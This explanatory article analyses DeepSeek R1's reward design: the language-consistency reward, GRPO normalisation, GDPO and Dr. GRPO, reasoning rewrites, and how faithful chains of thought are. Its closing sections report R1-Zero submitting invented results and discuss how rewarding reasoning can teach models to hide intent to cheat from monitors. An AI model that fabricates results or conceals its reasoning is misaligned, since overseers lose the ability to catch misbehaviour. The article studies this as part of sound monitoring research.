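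With the gradual method, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 38.3% on MMATH across the five languages, compared with 40.0% for accuracy-only training and 31.8% for the simple bonus. It therefore avoided most of the loss measured with the simple bonus. The models it was compared with were fine-tuned on different data, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

Another comparison better isolates the effect of raising the threshold gradually. Wang and colleagues tried a version that rewarded correct answers in proportion to the share of lines in the target language, much as DeepSeek's formula uses the share of words. Consistency rose faster than with the gradual threshold, but accuracy was lower throughout training. They argue that the direct reward makes the model switch languages before it has learned to reason well in the new one.

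*Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes CURE-Med, a method for medical questions in 13 languages that checks the language of the final answer but not of the chain of thought. Users get an answer they can read, and the model can reason in whichever language works best. DeepSeek also wanted R1's reasoning to be readable, so checking only the answer would not have been enough.

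## How the rewards are added together

DeepSeek never used the language-consistency reward on its own. It added it to other rewards, so its influence on training depends on how much those rewards vary within the same group of answers. For R1-Zero, the sum had two terms:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the two have the same weight. In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward directly:

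$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{lang}}$$

If the format reward is 0 or 1, like the accuracy reward, the total runs from 0 to 3. For the second RL stage, DeepSeek gives a broader formula:

$$r = r_{\text{reasoning}} + r_{\text{general}} + r_{\text{lang}}$$

In the formula, the reasoning reward is accuracy plus format, and the general reward is a neural reward model's score plus format. Read literally, the formula adds both rewards for every question, so format counts twice and a math solution also gets a helpfulness score. DeepSeek presumably meant to apply only one of the two rewards to each question. It treated general requests similarly, sorting each into a helpfulness set or a safety set and using only the matching reward model.

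DeepSeek does not say how it scaled the reward models' scores. In its published example of reward hacking, the helpfulness score rose on an axis that runs from 3 to 5. A one-point difference on that scale between two answers to the same request is as large as the difference in language-consistency reward between reasoning entirely in the right language and entirely in the wrong one.

### What plain addition rewards

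Suppose a model answers an English question twice, using the tags correctly both times. One answer is correct but has reasoning entirely in Chinese, so it earns 1 for accuracy, 1 for format and 0 for language. The other is wrong but has reasoning entirely in English, so it earns 0 for accuracy, 1 for format and 1 for language. Both total 2 points and get the same advantage. As with the tie between tagged and untagged answers, a response that does both things well scores higher, since a correct answer with English reasoning earns 3.

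Adding the rewards also determines how much extra accuracy makes up for mixing languages. An answer with a tenth of its words in the wrong language loses 0.1 points. Using those words still raises the total reward on average if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Occasional switches lower the reward very little. On Chinese versions of MATH problems, R1-Zero wrote about 0.8% of its tokens in the other language. A similar share of words would lower the reward by 0.008 points, less than the average gain of 0.01 from one extra correct answer in 100.

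### What division by the standard deviation does

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so this trade-off varies from one question to the next. The calculation below is derived from DeepSeek's published formulas, but DeepSeek did not report it.

Take 16 answers to one question, the number DeepSeek sampled for R1. All 16 are correct and well formatted. Fifteen have a language consistency of 1.0 and one has 0.9, so fifteen earn 3 points and one earns 2.9. The mean is 2.99375 and the standard deviation is about 0.0242. The advantage of the odd answer is

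$$\frac{2.9 - 2.99375}{0.0242} \approx -3.87$$

and each of the others gets about 0.26. Now suppose that all 16 answers are in the right language and one of them is wrong. The wrong answer earns 2 points and the others earn 3, and its advantage is again −3.87. Training pushes as hard against a correct answer with a few Chinese words as it would against a single wrong answer.

The size of the gap cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If one answer in 16 scores lower and the rest tie, its advantage is −√15, whether it lost a full point or a thousandth of a point. A smaller weight on the language reward, such as the 0.1 Mistral chose for its bonus, would not change this under R1's formula.

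The same drop in language consistency has little effect in a group with both right and wrong answers. Suppose that eight answers are correct and eight are wrong, and one of the correct ones has a consistency of 0.9. The standard deviation is about 0.49, nearly all of it due to accuracy. The correct answer with the foreign words gets an advantage of 0.82, while the other correct answers get 1.02. This difference of 0.2 compares with 4.1 in the group where every answer was correct.

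If p is the share of correct answers and the language differences are small, the accuracy reward alone gives a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). A difference of d in language consistency therefore changes the advantage by about

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

For d = 0.1, this value is 0.2 when half the answers are correct and 0.4 when 15 of 16 are. The approximation fails when a question's answers are all correct or all wrong, because accuracy then contributes no variation. If the format rewards are also equal, the language reward determines the whole update, so it has the most weight on these questions.

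*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the same factor, 1/√(p(1−p)), as the weight GRPO gives to improvement on a question with success rate p. The weight is smallest, at 2, when p is one half, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. In this analysis, the weighting is part of GRPO's objective, because dividing by the standard deviation amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of p. With only an accuracy reward, the weight has no effect when every answer gets the same result, but a second reward can add differences between those answers for it to amplify.

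*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives some idea of how often groups are uniform. In its training runs with eight answers per question, the hardest category of questions contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy questions. On the other steps when these questions came up, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, so the algorithm discarded the group. When a group did contribute, dividing by the standard deviation scaled up the hardest questions only about 17% more than the easy ones. Discarding groups therefore had a larger effect than this scaling. If those runs had included a graded language reward, many of the discarded groups would have produced updates based on language alone.

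On questions the model always solves, letting the language reward decide which answers training favours may be harmless or even useful, since the model can make its language more consistent without competition from the accuracy reward. This is more worrying on questions the model never solves, because training would favour wrong answers in the right language over wrong answers that tried something in another language, and models sometimes switch languages when they are stuck.

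The example with a single odd answer is deliberately extreme. In a real group, consistency would probably vary across many answers, and few advantages would be as large as −3.87. DeepSeek does not describe discarding groups in which all the answers were right or all were wrong, but it might have done so, and that would remove the effect. The small model that DeepSeek trained with the language reward lost little or no accuracy, so the division did no serious harm there. DeepSeek could test the derivation by sorting its training questions by success rate. If the derivation is right, consistency should improve fastest on the questions with the highest and lowest success rates.

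### Dropping the division

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues, the group that tested DeepSeek's template on Qwen models, proposed removing the division. They argued that it gives more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, which they called a "question-level difficulty bias". GRPO scales each question separately. Many other RL methods also normalise advantages, but usually across a whole batch of questions, so every question gets the same scaling.

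Without the division, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. In the group of 16 correct answers, the one with a consistency of 0.9 gets −0.094, and a single wrong answer would get −0.94, which preserves the one-to-ten ratio in the original rewards.

Their modified algorithm, Dr. GRPO, also removes the division by answer length. GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each answer, so a model can reduce the penalty per token on a wrong answer by making it longer. Liu and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length, which people take as a sign of deeper reasoning.

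"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" reports an experiment in which a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on MATH questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, the responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on five benchmarks, with similar accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the experiment did not test them separately. Most of the change in length probably came from removing the division by response length. The only reward was for correct answers, so the experiment could not show what happens to a small secondary reward.

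A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), tested the effect of removing only the division by the standard deviation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to express its uncertainty accurately scored 0.06 higher on average without the division. This is only mild evidence that removing it helps in general, because the test used one model on an unusual task.

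### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, came to the problem from the opposite side. They work at NVIDIA and are a different group from the one behind Dr. GRPO. Their complaint is that GRPO loses information when it normalises a sum. Suppose that a model writes two answers and can earn two rewards, each 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer in the second pair achieved twice as much. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which would turn the −3.87 above into −3.75.)

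One method normalises each reward within the group, adds the normalised rewards, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, two responses with reward totals of 0 and 2 get −1.41 and 1.41, while two with totals of 0 and 1 get −0.71 and 0.71.

The researchers first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model has to choose a software function and fill in its parameters. The model earned up to 3 points for a correct call, lost up to 3 for a bad one, and got 1 point for the right format. These are the averages over five runs with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters:

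| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA attribute this to unstable training. The derivation for R1 suggests another possible cause. Format can change the reward by only 1 point, while correctness can change it by 6. When the calls in a group are equally good or bad, the division makes a small difference in format count as much as a large one would. This may be how the model learned the format under GRPO. If so, the same division that gives too much weight to a few Chinese words can also help the model learn from a reward that would otherwise be too small to have an effect.

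GDPO does not solve the problem for a language reward like DeepSeek's, which is the share of words in the target language. When all 16 answers are correct, normalising the language reward separately still gives −3.87 to the one answer with lower consistency. In the group with eight correct answers, GDPO does worse than GRPO. The correct answer with a consistency of 0.9 gets 1 for accuracy and −3.87 for language, a total of −2.87, while a wrong answer entirely in the target language gets about −0.74. The final rescaling does not change this order, so training would penalise the correct answer more than the wrong ones.

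A lower weight helps here because GDPO applies weights after normalising. With a weight of 0.1 on language, the correct answer gets 0.61 and the wrong ones get about −0.97. But the correct answer would still get 0.61 if it were entirely in Chinese, because normalising removes the size of the gap in language scores. NVIDIA's secondary rewards were all 0 or 1, so its experiments did not include this case.

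The paper also overstates what GDPO does in one of its own examples. Two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so all three total 1 point. The researchers write that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages would all be zero, because each answer's two normalised rewards cancel out. For the same reason, GDPO would tie a correct answer in the wrong language with a wrong answer in the right one if they were the only two in the group.

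GDPO's results in mathematics are good but less uniform than the abstract suggests. The researchers trained three models on competition problems, rewarding correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, GDPO beat GRPO on all five benchmarks, including AIME, where its accuracy was 29.4% and GRPO's was 23.1%. Under GRPO, that model's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. On the two larger models, GRPO scored slightly higher on several benchmarks. Others have since adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it for a search system.

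### Paying secondary rewards only for correct answers

In the same mathematics runs, the models learned to keep their responses short, earning nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while accuracy fell. When the researchers lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 on the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, the share of over-long responses on AIME hardly changed. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

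They attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since writing less is easier for a model than solving more problems. For GRPO, the cancellation described above probably contributed too, because changing the weight has no effect in groups where every answer is equally correct. But the cancellation can't be the whole explanation, since GDPO was also insensitive to the weight.

The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. These are the results for the same model on AIME 2024:

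| Training | Accuracy (%) | Responses over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length rewarded if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length rewarded if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Making the reward conditional raised accuracy on AIME with both algorithms, but it also led to more long responses. Only GDPO with the conditional reward beat the untrained model. AIME has 30 problems, so a three-point gap is about one problem. On the other four benchmarks, the condition changed accuracy by two points or less, and it slightly lowered GRPO's scores on three of them.

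DeepSeek could have treated language the same way. A correct answer in the wrong language would then earn 2 points and a wrong answer in the right language only 1, which breaks the tie. On questions the model never solves, every answer would get a language reward of zero, so language could no longer affect the update. The problem would remain on questions the model always solves, where the one answer that differs from the rest would still get −3.87.

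Multilingual projects have combined these rewards in different ways. *Show Your Work in Swahili* points out that CURE-Med, a method for medical questions, adds its rewards without any condition, with weights of 0.65 for correctness, 0.30 for language and 0.05 for format. If the format is right, a correct answer in the wrong language receives 0.70 and a wrong answer in the right language receives 0.35, so the weights alone rank the correct answer higher. But a badly formatted response can still receive 0.95. *LANG* instead gives a response 1 if its language, format and answer are all right, and 0 otherwise. Success on one goal therefore can't make up for failure on another, but a correct solution in the wrong language receives no more than nonsense does. A model that rarely satisfies all three conditions will often produce groups of responses that all receive 0.

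### The recipes for DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek had changed its training method by December 2025. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company trained the model in a single RL stage that covered reasoning, human preferences and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. For reasoning and agent tasks, it used a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. The paper does not give their weights or list a separate format reward.

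V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. If DeepSeek still measured consistency as a share of words with a weight of 1, a correct answer with a consistency score of 0.9 would now get an advantage of −0.094 in a group where every other answer was perfect. DeepSeek adopted only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes, because it still averages over the tokens in each answer. This averaging reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. A length penalty would counteract this, although DeepSeek does not present the penalty as being for this purpose.

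Dropping the division is a disadvantage when a single stage includes very different tasks. Division puts every question on the same scale, whether the rewards for its answers differ by a tenth of a point or by three points. Without it, a reward with a wide range has more influence, so DeepSeek had to keep its rewards on comparable scales or accept that some tasks would dominate. DeepSeek does not discuss how it handled this.

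For general tasks, V3.2 replaced a reward model that outputs only a number with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment using a separate rubric for each prompt. R1 used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. V3.2 trained on general tasks and reasoning together in a stage that lasted thousands of steps, so DeepSeek was evidently less worried about reward hacking with the generative reward model. DeepSeek published no curve to show whether that confidence was justified.

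DeepSeek also found a way to keep the language stable without a reward. When generating answers for training, it excludes the least likely tokens at each point, a common technique called top-p sampling. It saves the list of excluded tokens and applies it again when updating the model, so both steps use the same set of possible tokens. DeepSeek reports that this combination preserves language consistency but gives no figures. The finding is consistent with the experiments in which less varied sampling kept a small Llama model reasoning in Ukrainian.

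DeepSeek adjusted the sum for an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale. It trained this model only on reasoning data and reduced the length penalty so that the model could produce longer reasoning. It also added the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, which brought a trained judge of proofs into the RL of a reasoning model, something DeepSeek had refused to do for R1.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. Each V4 model has three modes, from quick answers to maximum effort, and DeepSeek trained each mode with its own length penalty and context limit. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model in training also acts as the generative reward model, judging responses against rubrics. DeepSeek uses RL to improve this judging too. The company calls the resulting scores "highly robust" but reports no test of them. The claim needs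 testing because a model that grades its own work could come to favour its own mistakes.

| Part of the recipe | R1 | V3.2 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Rules and tests | Rules | Rules and tests |
| Format | Reward for tags | No separate reward listed | No separate reward listed |
| Language | Share of words in the target language | Reward, formula not given | No reward listed |
| Length | No term | Penalty | Separate penalty for each mode |
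| General tasks | Two neural reward models | Generative reward model with rubrics | The model itself, with rubrics |
| Division by standard deviation | Yes | No | Not stated |

DeepSeek adapted V4's training from V3.2's, so V4 may still use the language reward even though DeepSeek doesn't mention it. V4 also still marks its reasoning with think tags, but DeepSeek can now teach these through fine-tuning before RL starts.

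The larger change in V4 is that DeepSeek no longer trains the final model on a mixture of rewards. It uses RL to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then combines more than ten of them by distillation. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists by minimising

$$\sum_{i} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

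where π is the final model, the terms π with subscript E are the specialists, and the weights w reflect each one's importance. Within a specialist, DeepSeek still has to balance correctness against length. Across subjects, it now adds up distances from its specialists instead of rewards, so a helpfulness score and a test result no longer need a common scale.

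## Readability and what it cost

None of the rule-based rewards in R1's training measured whether a person could follow the reasoning. The accuracy reward depended on the final answer, the format reward on the tags, and the language-consistency reward on the language of each word. A pages-long English paragraph that repeated the same calculation could receive the full reward on all three if it led to the right answer. DeepSeek therefore addressed most readability problems through its fine-tuning examples.

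Besides mixing languages, R1-Zero could omit the markdown formatting that makes an answer easy to find, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Guo and colleagues add that the model's summary, the part after the reasoning, gave only the final result. A user who wanted to know why the result was right had to search the chain of thought.

DeepSeek fine-tuned Dev2 on readable examples and then trained it with the language-consistency reward, but still describes its output as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". Before reusing that output, the company discarded chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The language reward had therefore not eliminated language mixing, and nothing in the first RL stage had discouraged long paragraphs.

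Accuracy and legibility can diverge much more than this. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes RL on mathematics problems with small R1-distilled models. Several training set-ups produced high accuracy together with strange reasoning that contained nonsensical tokens, especially at high sampling temperatures, which make the choice of each token more random.

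DeepSeek used its readability rules on paragraph length and repeated passages only to choose training examples. It could have turned them into rewards, since a program can easily check both. But a reward for short paragraphs would have been easy to exploit, because a model could insert line breaks anywhere. A filter carries less of this risk, because the model does not train against it.

### How DeepSeek rewrote the reasoning

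DeepSeek tried several ways to get readable examples for the cold-start data. It gave models a long chain of thought to imitate, asked models directly for detailed answers with reflection and checking, and collected R1-Zero's more readable outputs for annotators to improve.

Guo and colleagues had R1-Zero answer each question at a temperature of 1.0, high enough to give varied attempts. Programs removed wrong answers, repetitive text and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the answers in a conversational style, and a language model used those rewrites as examples to produce more.

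DeepSeek-V3 also refined the reasoning and the summaries. DeepSeek told it to translate the thinking process into the language of the question to deal with language mixing. The earlier filter should already have removed most mixed text, so the translation presumably helped mainly with reasoning written entirely in the wrong language and any mixing the filter missed.

R1-Zero's answers were bare, so DeepSeek gave a language model the question and the chain of thought and asked it for a clean solution that showed the key steps and put the final answer in a box. The prompt prohibited colloquial language, so the finished examples combined informal reasoning with a formal summary. It also prohibited any step or conclusion that was not in the chain of thought. Without that rule, the summary could have presented a proof that R1-Zero never found. The rule was only an instruction, and DeepSeek does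 not report how often the model broke it.

DeepSeek handled very easy questions separately, showing V3 short worked examples to keep the answers to simple sums concise. In one example, three sentences of thought are enough to add 5 and 4.

The second round of fine-tuning was far larger, with 804,745 samples. About 395,000 were on mathematics, 211,000 on code, 178,000 on general subjects, and 20,000 on science and logic. For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek relied on the filters it had applied to Dev2's output. The mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens, so even tidy reasoning took a long time to read, and most users would depend on the summary.

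For some general requests, DeepSeek had V3 write a chain of thought before answering. It set out three principles for the style of this thinking:

- Paragraphs should be short.
- The tone should be conversational, without technical formatting such as markdown.
- The thinking should begin with the user's whole situation, including needs the user has not stated.

A greeting such as "hello" got no chain of thought. Annotators checked the outputs for accuracy. Guo and colleagues report that these "artificial reasoning traces" helped the model interpret requests more precisely, but they give no figures for the improvement.

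### First-person reasoning and trust

DeepSeek says it used cold-start data mainly to make a better product. Users tend to find a response more intuitive and engaging when the reasoning sounds like a person's own thoughts. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided first-person pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". One mathematics example from the larger fine-tuning set begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and soon adds "Hmm, okay, let me break this down."

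In the same passage, Guo and colleagues warn that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users". They say that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects heuristics that DeepSeek engineered, and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. This warning is in tension with the decision to adopt the style because users like it. A model can learn to write "hmm" because annotators favoured a conversational tone, whether or not its answer is likely to be wrong, so readers may be misled if they take the word as a sign of doubt or its absence as a sign of confidence.

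Some of the human-sounding text appeared without rewriting. An intermediate version of R1-Zero, which had no cold-start examples, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" partway through its algebra and then went back over the problem. The preprint presents this as evidence that a model can learn to reconsider its approach through RL. DeepSeek's later remark about engineered heuristics therefore explains R1's pronouns and tone better than it explains the habit of checking.

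Guo and colleagues also concede that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors". If so, making that reasoning more like a person's could discard something useful.

### Scores from R1-Zero to R1

The Nature version and the matching revision of *DeepSeek-R1* include scores for every checkpoint. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 (%) |
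|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 |
| R1 Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on cold-start data | 59.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | First RL stage, starting from Dev1 | 74.0 |
| R1 Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 |
| R1 | Second RL stage, starting from Dev3 | 79.8 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and Dev1 separately from the same base model, so the 19 points by which Dev1 trails R1-Zero reflect differences in training, not just the effect of making the text readable. The base model scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training. Dev1 reached 59.0% after training on a few thousand examples with no RL, while R1-Zero had 10,400 steps of RL.

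DeepSeek blames Dev1's lower score on the small cold-start set. That is plausible, but the rewriting could also have contributed, for instance by removing checks or false starts that help a model find the answer. DeepSeek could have tested this by fine-tuning a second model on R1-Zero's original solutions to the same questions and comparing it with Dev1. Equal scores would suggest that the small dataset was responsible, and a higher score for the second model would suggest that the rewriting did harm.

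The preprint described cold-start data more favourably, listing better performance than R1-Zero as one of its advantages. The finished R1 does outperform R1-Zero on AIME, but the cold-start data alone did not produce that advantage.

Dev2 regained 15 points in the first RL stage. That stage also introduced the language-consistency reward, but the scores don't isolate its effect on performance. The accuracy reward was raising performance at the same time, so the overall gain would hide any loss from the language reward. Dev2 finished 3.9 points below R1-Zero, but the two models also differed in starting point and training settings. To measure the language reward's effect, DeepSeek would have needed to train a second Dev2 without it. The only such comparison it published used a 7-billion-parameter model.

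Dev3 further complicates the comparison, because the language reward could affect it only through the text that Dev2 generated. DeepSeek filtered that text for language, paragraph length and code blocks, and Dev3 still scored 4.1 points higher than Dev2 on AIME. These filters may have reduced the gain, since DeepSeek also kept only correct solutions, which would be expected to raise the score.

From R1-Zero to the finished R1, accuracy on AIME rose by 1.9 points, or about half a problem on a 30-problem test. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 78.8% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO) and from 75.8% to 71.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

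If DeepSeek posed the CNMO questions in Chinese, that drop may have occurred because R1-Zero could switch to English when it helped, while training discouraged R1 from doing so. This would not explain the lower GPQA score, because GPQA's questions are in English. Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero did not switch languages on English mathematics problems. The training on general requests, the safety rewards or the rewritten style could also have lowered either score.

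The size of the apparent loss also depends on which version of R1-Zero's results one uses. In the January preprint, DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero scored 73.3% on GPQA and 71.0% on AIME. By those figures, R1 scored 1.8 points lower than R1-Zero on GPQA and 8.8 points higher on AIME. The loss looks larger in the later version because DeepSeek reported better results for R1-Zero, while R1's final scores stayed the same.

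R1 was clearly better than R1-Zero at programming, scoring 65.9% on LiveCodeBench to R1-Zero's 50.0% and reaching a Codeforces rating of 2,029, up from 1,444. Instruction following also improved, starting with Dev1. On IF-Eval, which tests whether responses obey instructions about their format, the finished model scored 83.3%, though DeepSeek-V3 had scored 86.1%. The preprint links R1's result to instruction-following data in the last stages of fine-tuning and RL. Neither improvement can be credited to readability, because R1's training was also much more varied than R1-Zero's.

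DeepSeek did not publish a measure of how easily people could follow either model's reasoning, so there is no figure for the gain in readability to compare with the nine-point loss on CNMO. The judge on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, two tests of open-ended answers, saw only R1's final summary, so the high scores there don't measure the readability of the chain of thought. DeepSeek's claim that the changes made the reasoning more readable is still credible, given how directly it edited the examples.

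### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it shows what led the model to its answer. Both clear and messy explanations can include or omit the deciding factor. DeepSeek used filters and rewriting to improve clarity, and neither tested for faithfulness.

Researchers often study faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers option C. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of such cases.

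Chen and colleagues had earlier put R1's rate at only 39%. *Lie to Me* offers three reasons for the difference. Its hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier for R1 to notice and mention. The version of R1 available through an online service may have changed since the earlier tests. The language model that judged the responses also used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The gap of nearly 36 points suggests that neither figure is a fixed property of R1. Both studies still found that R1's explanations, however fluent, often leave out what influenced it.

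R1 may nevertheless be more faithful than models without reasoning training. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models, across different types of cue. It suggests that rule-based rewards encourage faithfulness, possibly because an answer matcher does not penalise a model for admitting that it followed a cue, whereas a model of human preferences might if people dislike the admission.

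The accuracy reward gives no direct incentive for honesty either. A correct answer earns 1 point whether its reasoning mentions the hint or invents a different justification. The paper also acknowledges that technical documentation was not available for all the reasoning models, so the difference could not be tied to their rewards. This link is especially hard to judge for R1, which learned from rewritten reasoning and preference-based rewards as well as rule-based ones.

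Once annotators and V3 had rewritten a chain of thought, it was no longer a record of how R1-Zero reached its answer. R1's own chain of thought can still affect its answer, because R1 generates it first and each new token depends on the text so far. But R1 learned partly from text that people had edited to sound natural, so the fact that its reasoning sounds natural is not evidence that it shows how R1 reached the answer.

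### Whether to reward the chain of thought

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward depends directly on the text of the reasoning. One defense of such a reward is that reasoning text deteriorates when no reward depends on it, as language consistency did in DeepSeek's experiment. Dev2's untidy output and the nonsensical tokens in the R1-distilled models also suggest that reasoning can be unreadable even when the answer is correct.

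*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* argues that weaker models should also be able to follow a strong model's reasoning, since they may have to monitor it or learn from it. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned its small distilled models on R1's reasoning data.

Prompting a model to reason more clearly is a poor substitute for training it to do so. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests of whether models follow instructions about their chains of thought, such as not using the word "chromosome" when reasoning about a genetics question. R1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that telling a model distilled from R1 to think in Korean had almost no effect.

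The argument against rewarding the reasoning is that it may teach a model to hide what overseers need to see. A chain of thought can reveal that a model intends to cheat, as R1-Zero's did when the model submitted invented results in Thaman's tests. If a grader penalises such statements, the model can improve its score by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats a model that states its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that doesn't, and the company tests for this property during training.

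OpenAI published guidelines for RL training on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines, which do not cover deployment, still allow graders to penalise a model for exploiting its test environment.

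OpenAI had not always kept to this rule. Graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some of the RL training for its recent models. The company presented evidence that this had not made monitoring less effective. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The episode suggests that some exposure to graders does not necessarily make a chain of thought useless for monitoring, but it does not suggest that developers can safely reward its content on purpose.

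OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* also describes the low scores for following instructions about reasoning as reassuring for safety, because overseers read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The Decoder adds that RL with checkable rewards reduced models' ability to follow such instructions by more than a factor of ten. However, a model that fails to change its reasoning on request may still learn to change it through training. DeepSeek's language experiment shows that a simple reward can alter the reasoning text over thousands of steps.

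Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to produce safe-looking answers can also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. The reasoning text can become less informative for other reasons too. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that OpenAI compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps.

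Read literally, OpenAI's guideline would rule out the language-consistency reward, because computing it requires counting the words in the reasoning. The risk of teaching the model to hide cheating is smaller than with a grader that judges content. An English sentence that admits to cheating has the same share of English words as one that doesn't, so the reward gives the model no direct reason to hide the admission. The format reward is even safer because it checks only the tags.

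R1's safety model, which scored the reasoning as well as the summary, is much closer to what OpenAI warns against. Suppose R1 refuses a dangerous request twice, but in one chain of thought it first works out part of the procedure. If these are the only two responses in the group and the safety model scores that one lower, its advantage is −1 and the other's is 1. Training then makes reasoning that works out the procedure less likely. R1 might learn not to work it out, or only not to write it down, and the reward would be the same in both cases.

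DeepSeek scored the whole response to catch harmful content that arises while the model is writing. This makes sense for a model whose users can read the reasoning, because dangerous instructions do harm there even if the final answer is a refusal. DeepSeek used the safety model for only 400 steps, which limits how much R1 could have learned to conceal, but it did not report whether R1's reasoning became less candid. It could have checked by giving R1 the same questions with planted hints before and after those steps and counting how often R1 acknowledged the hints.
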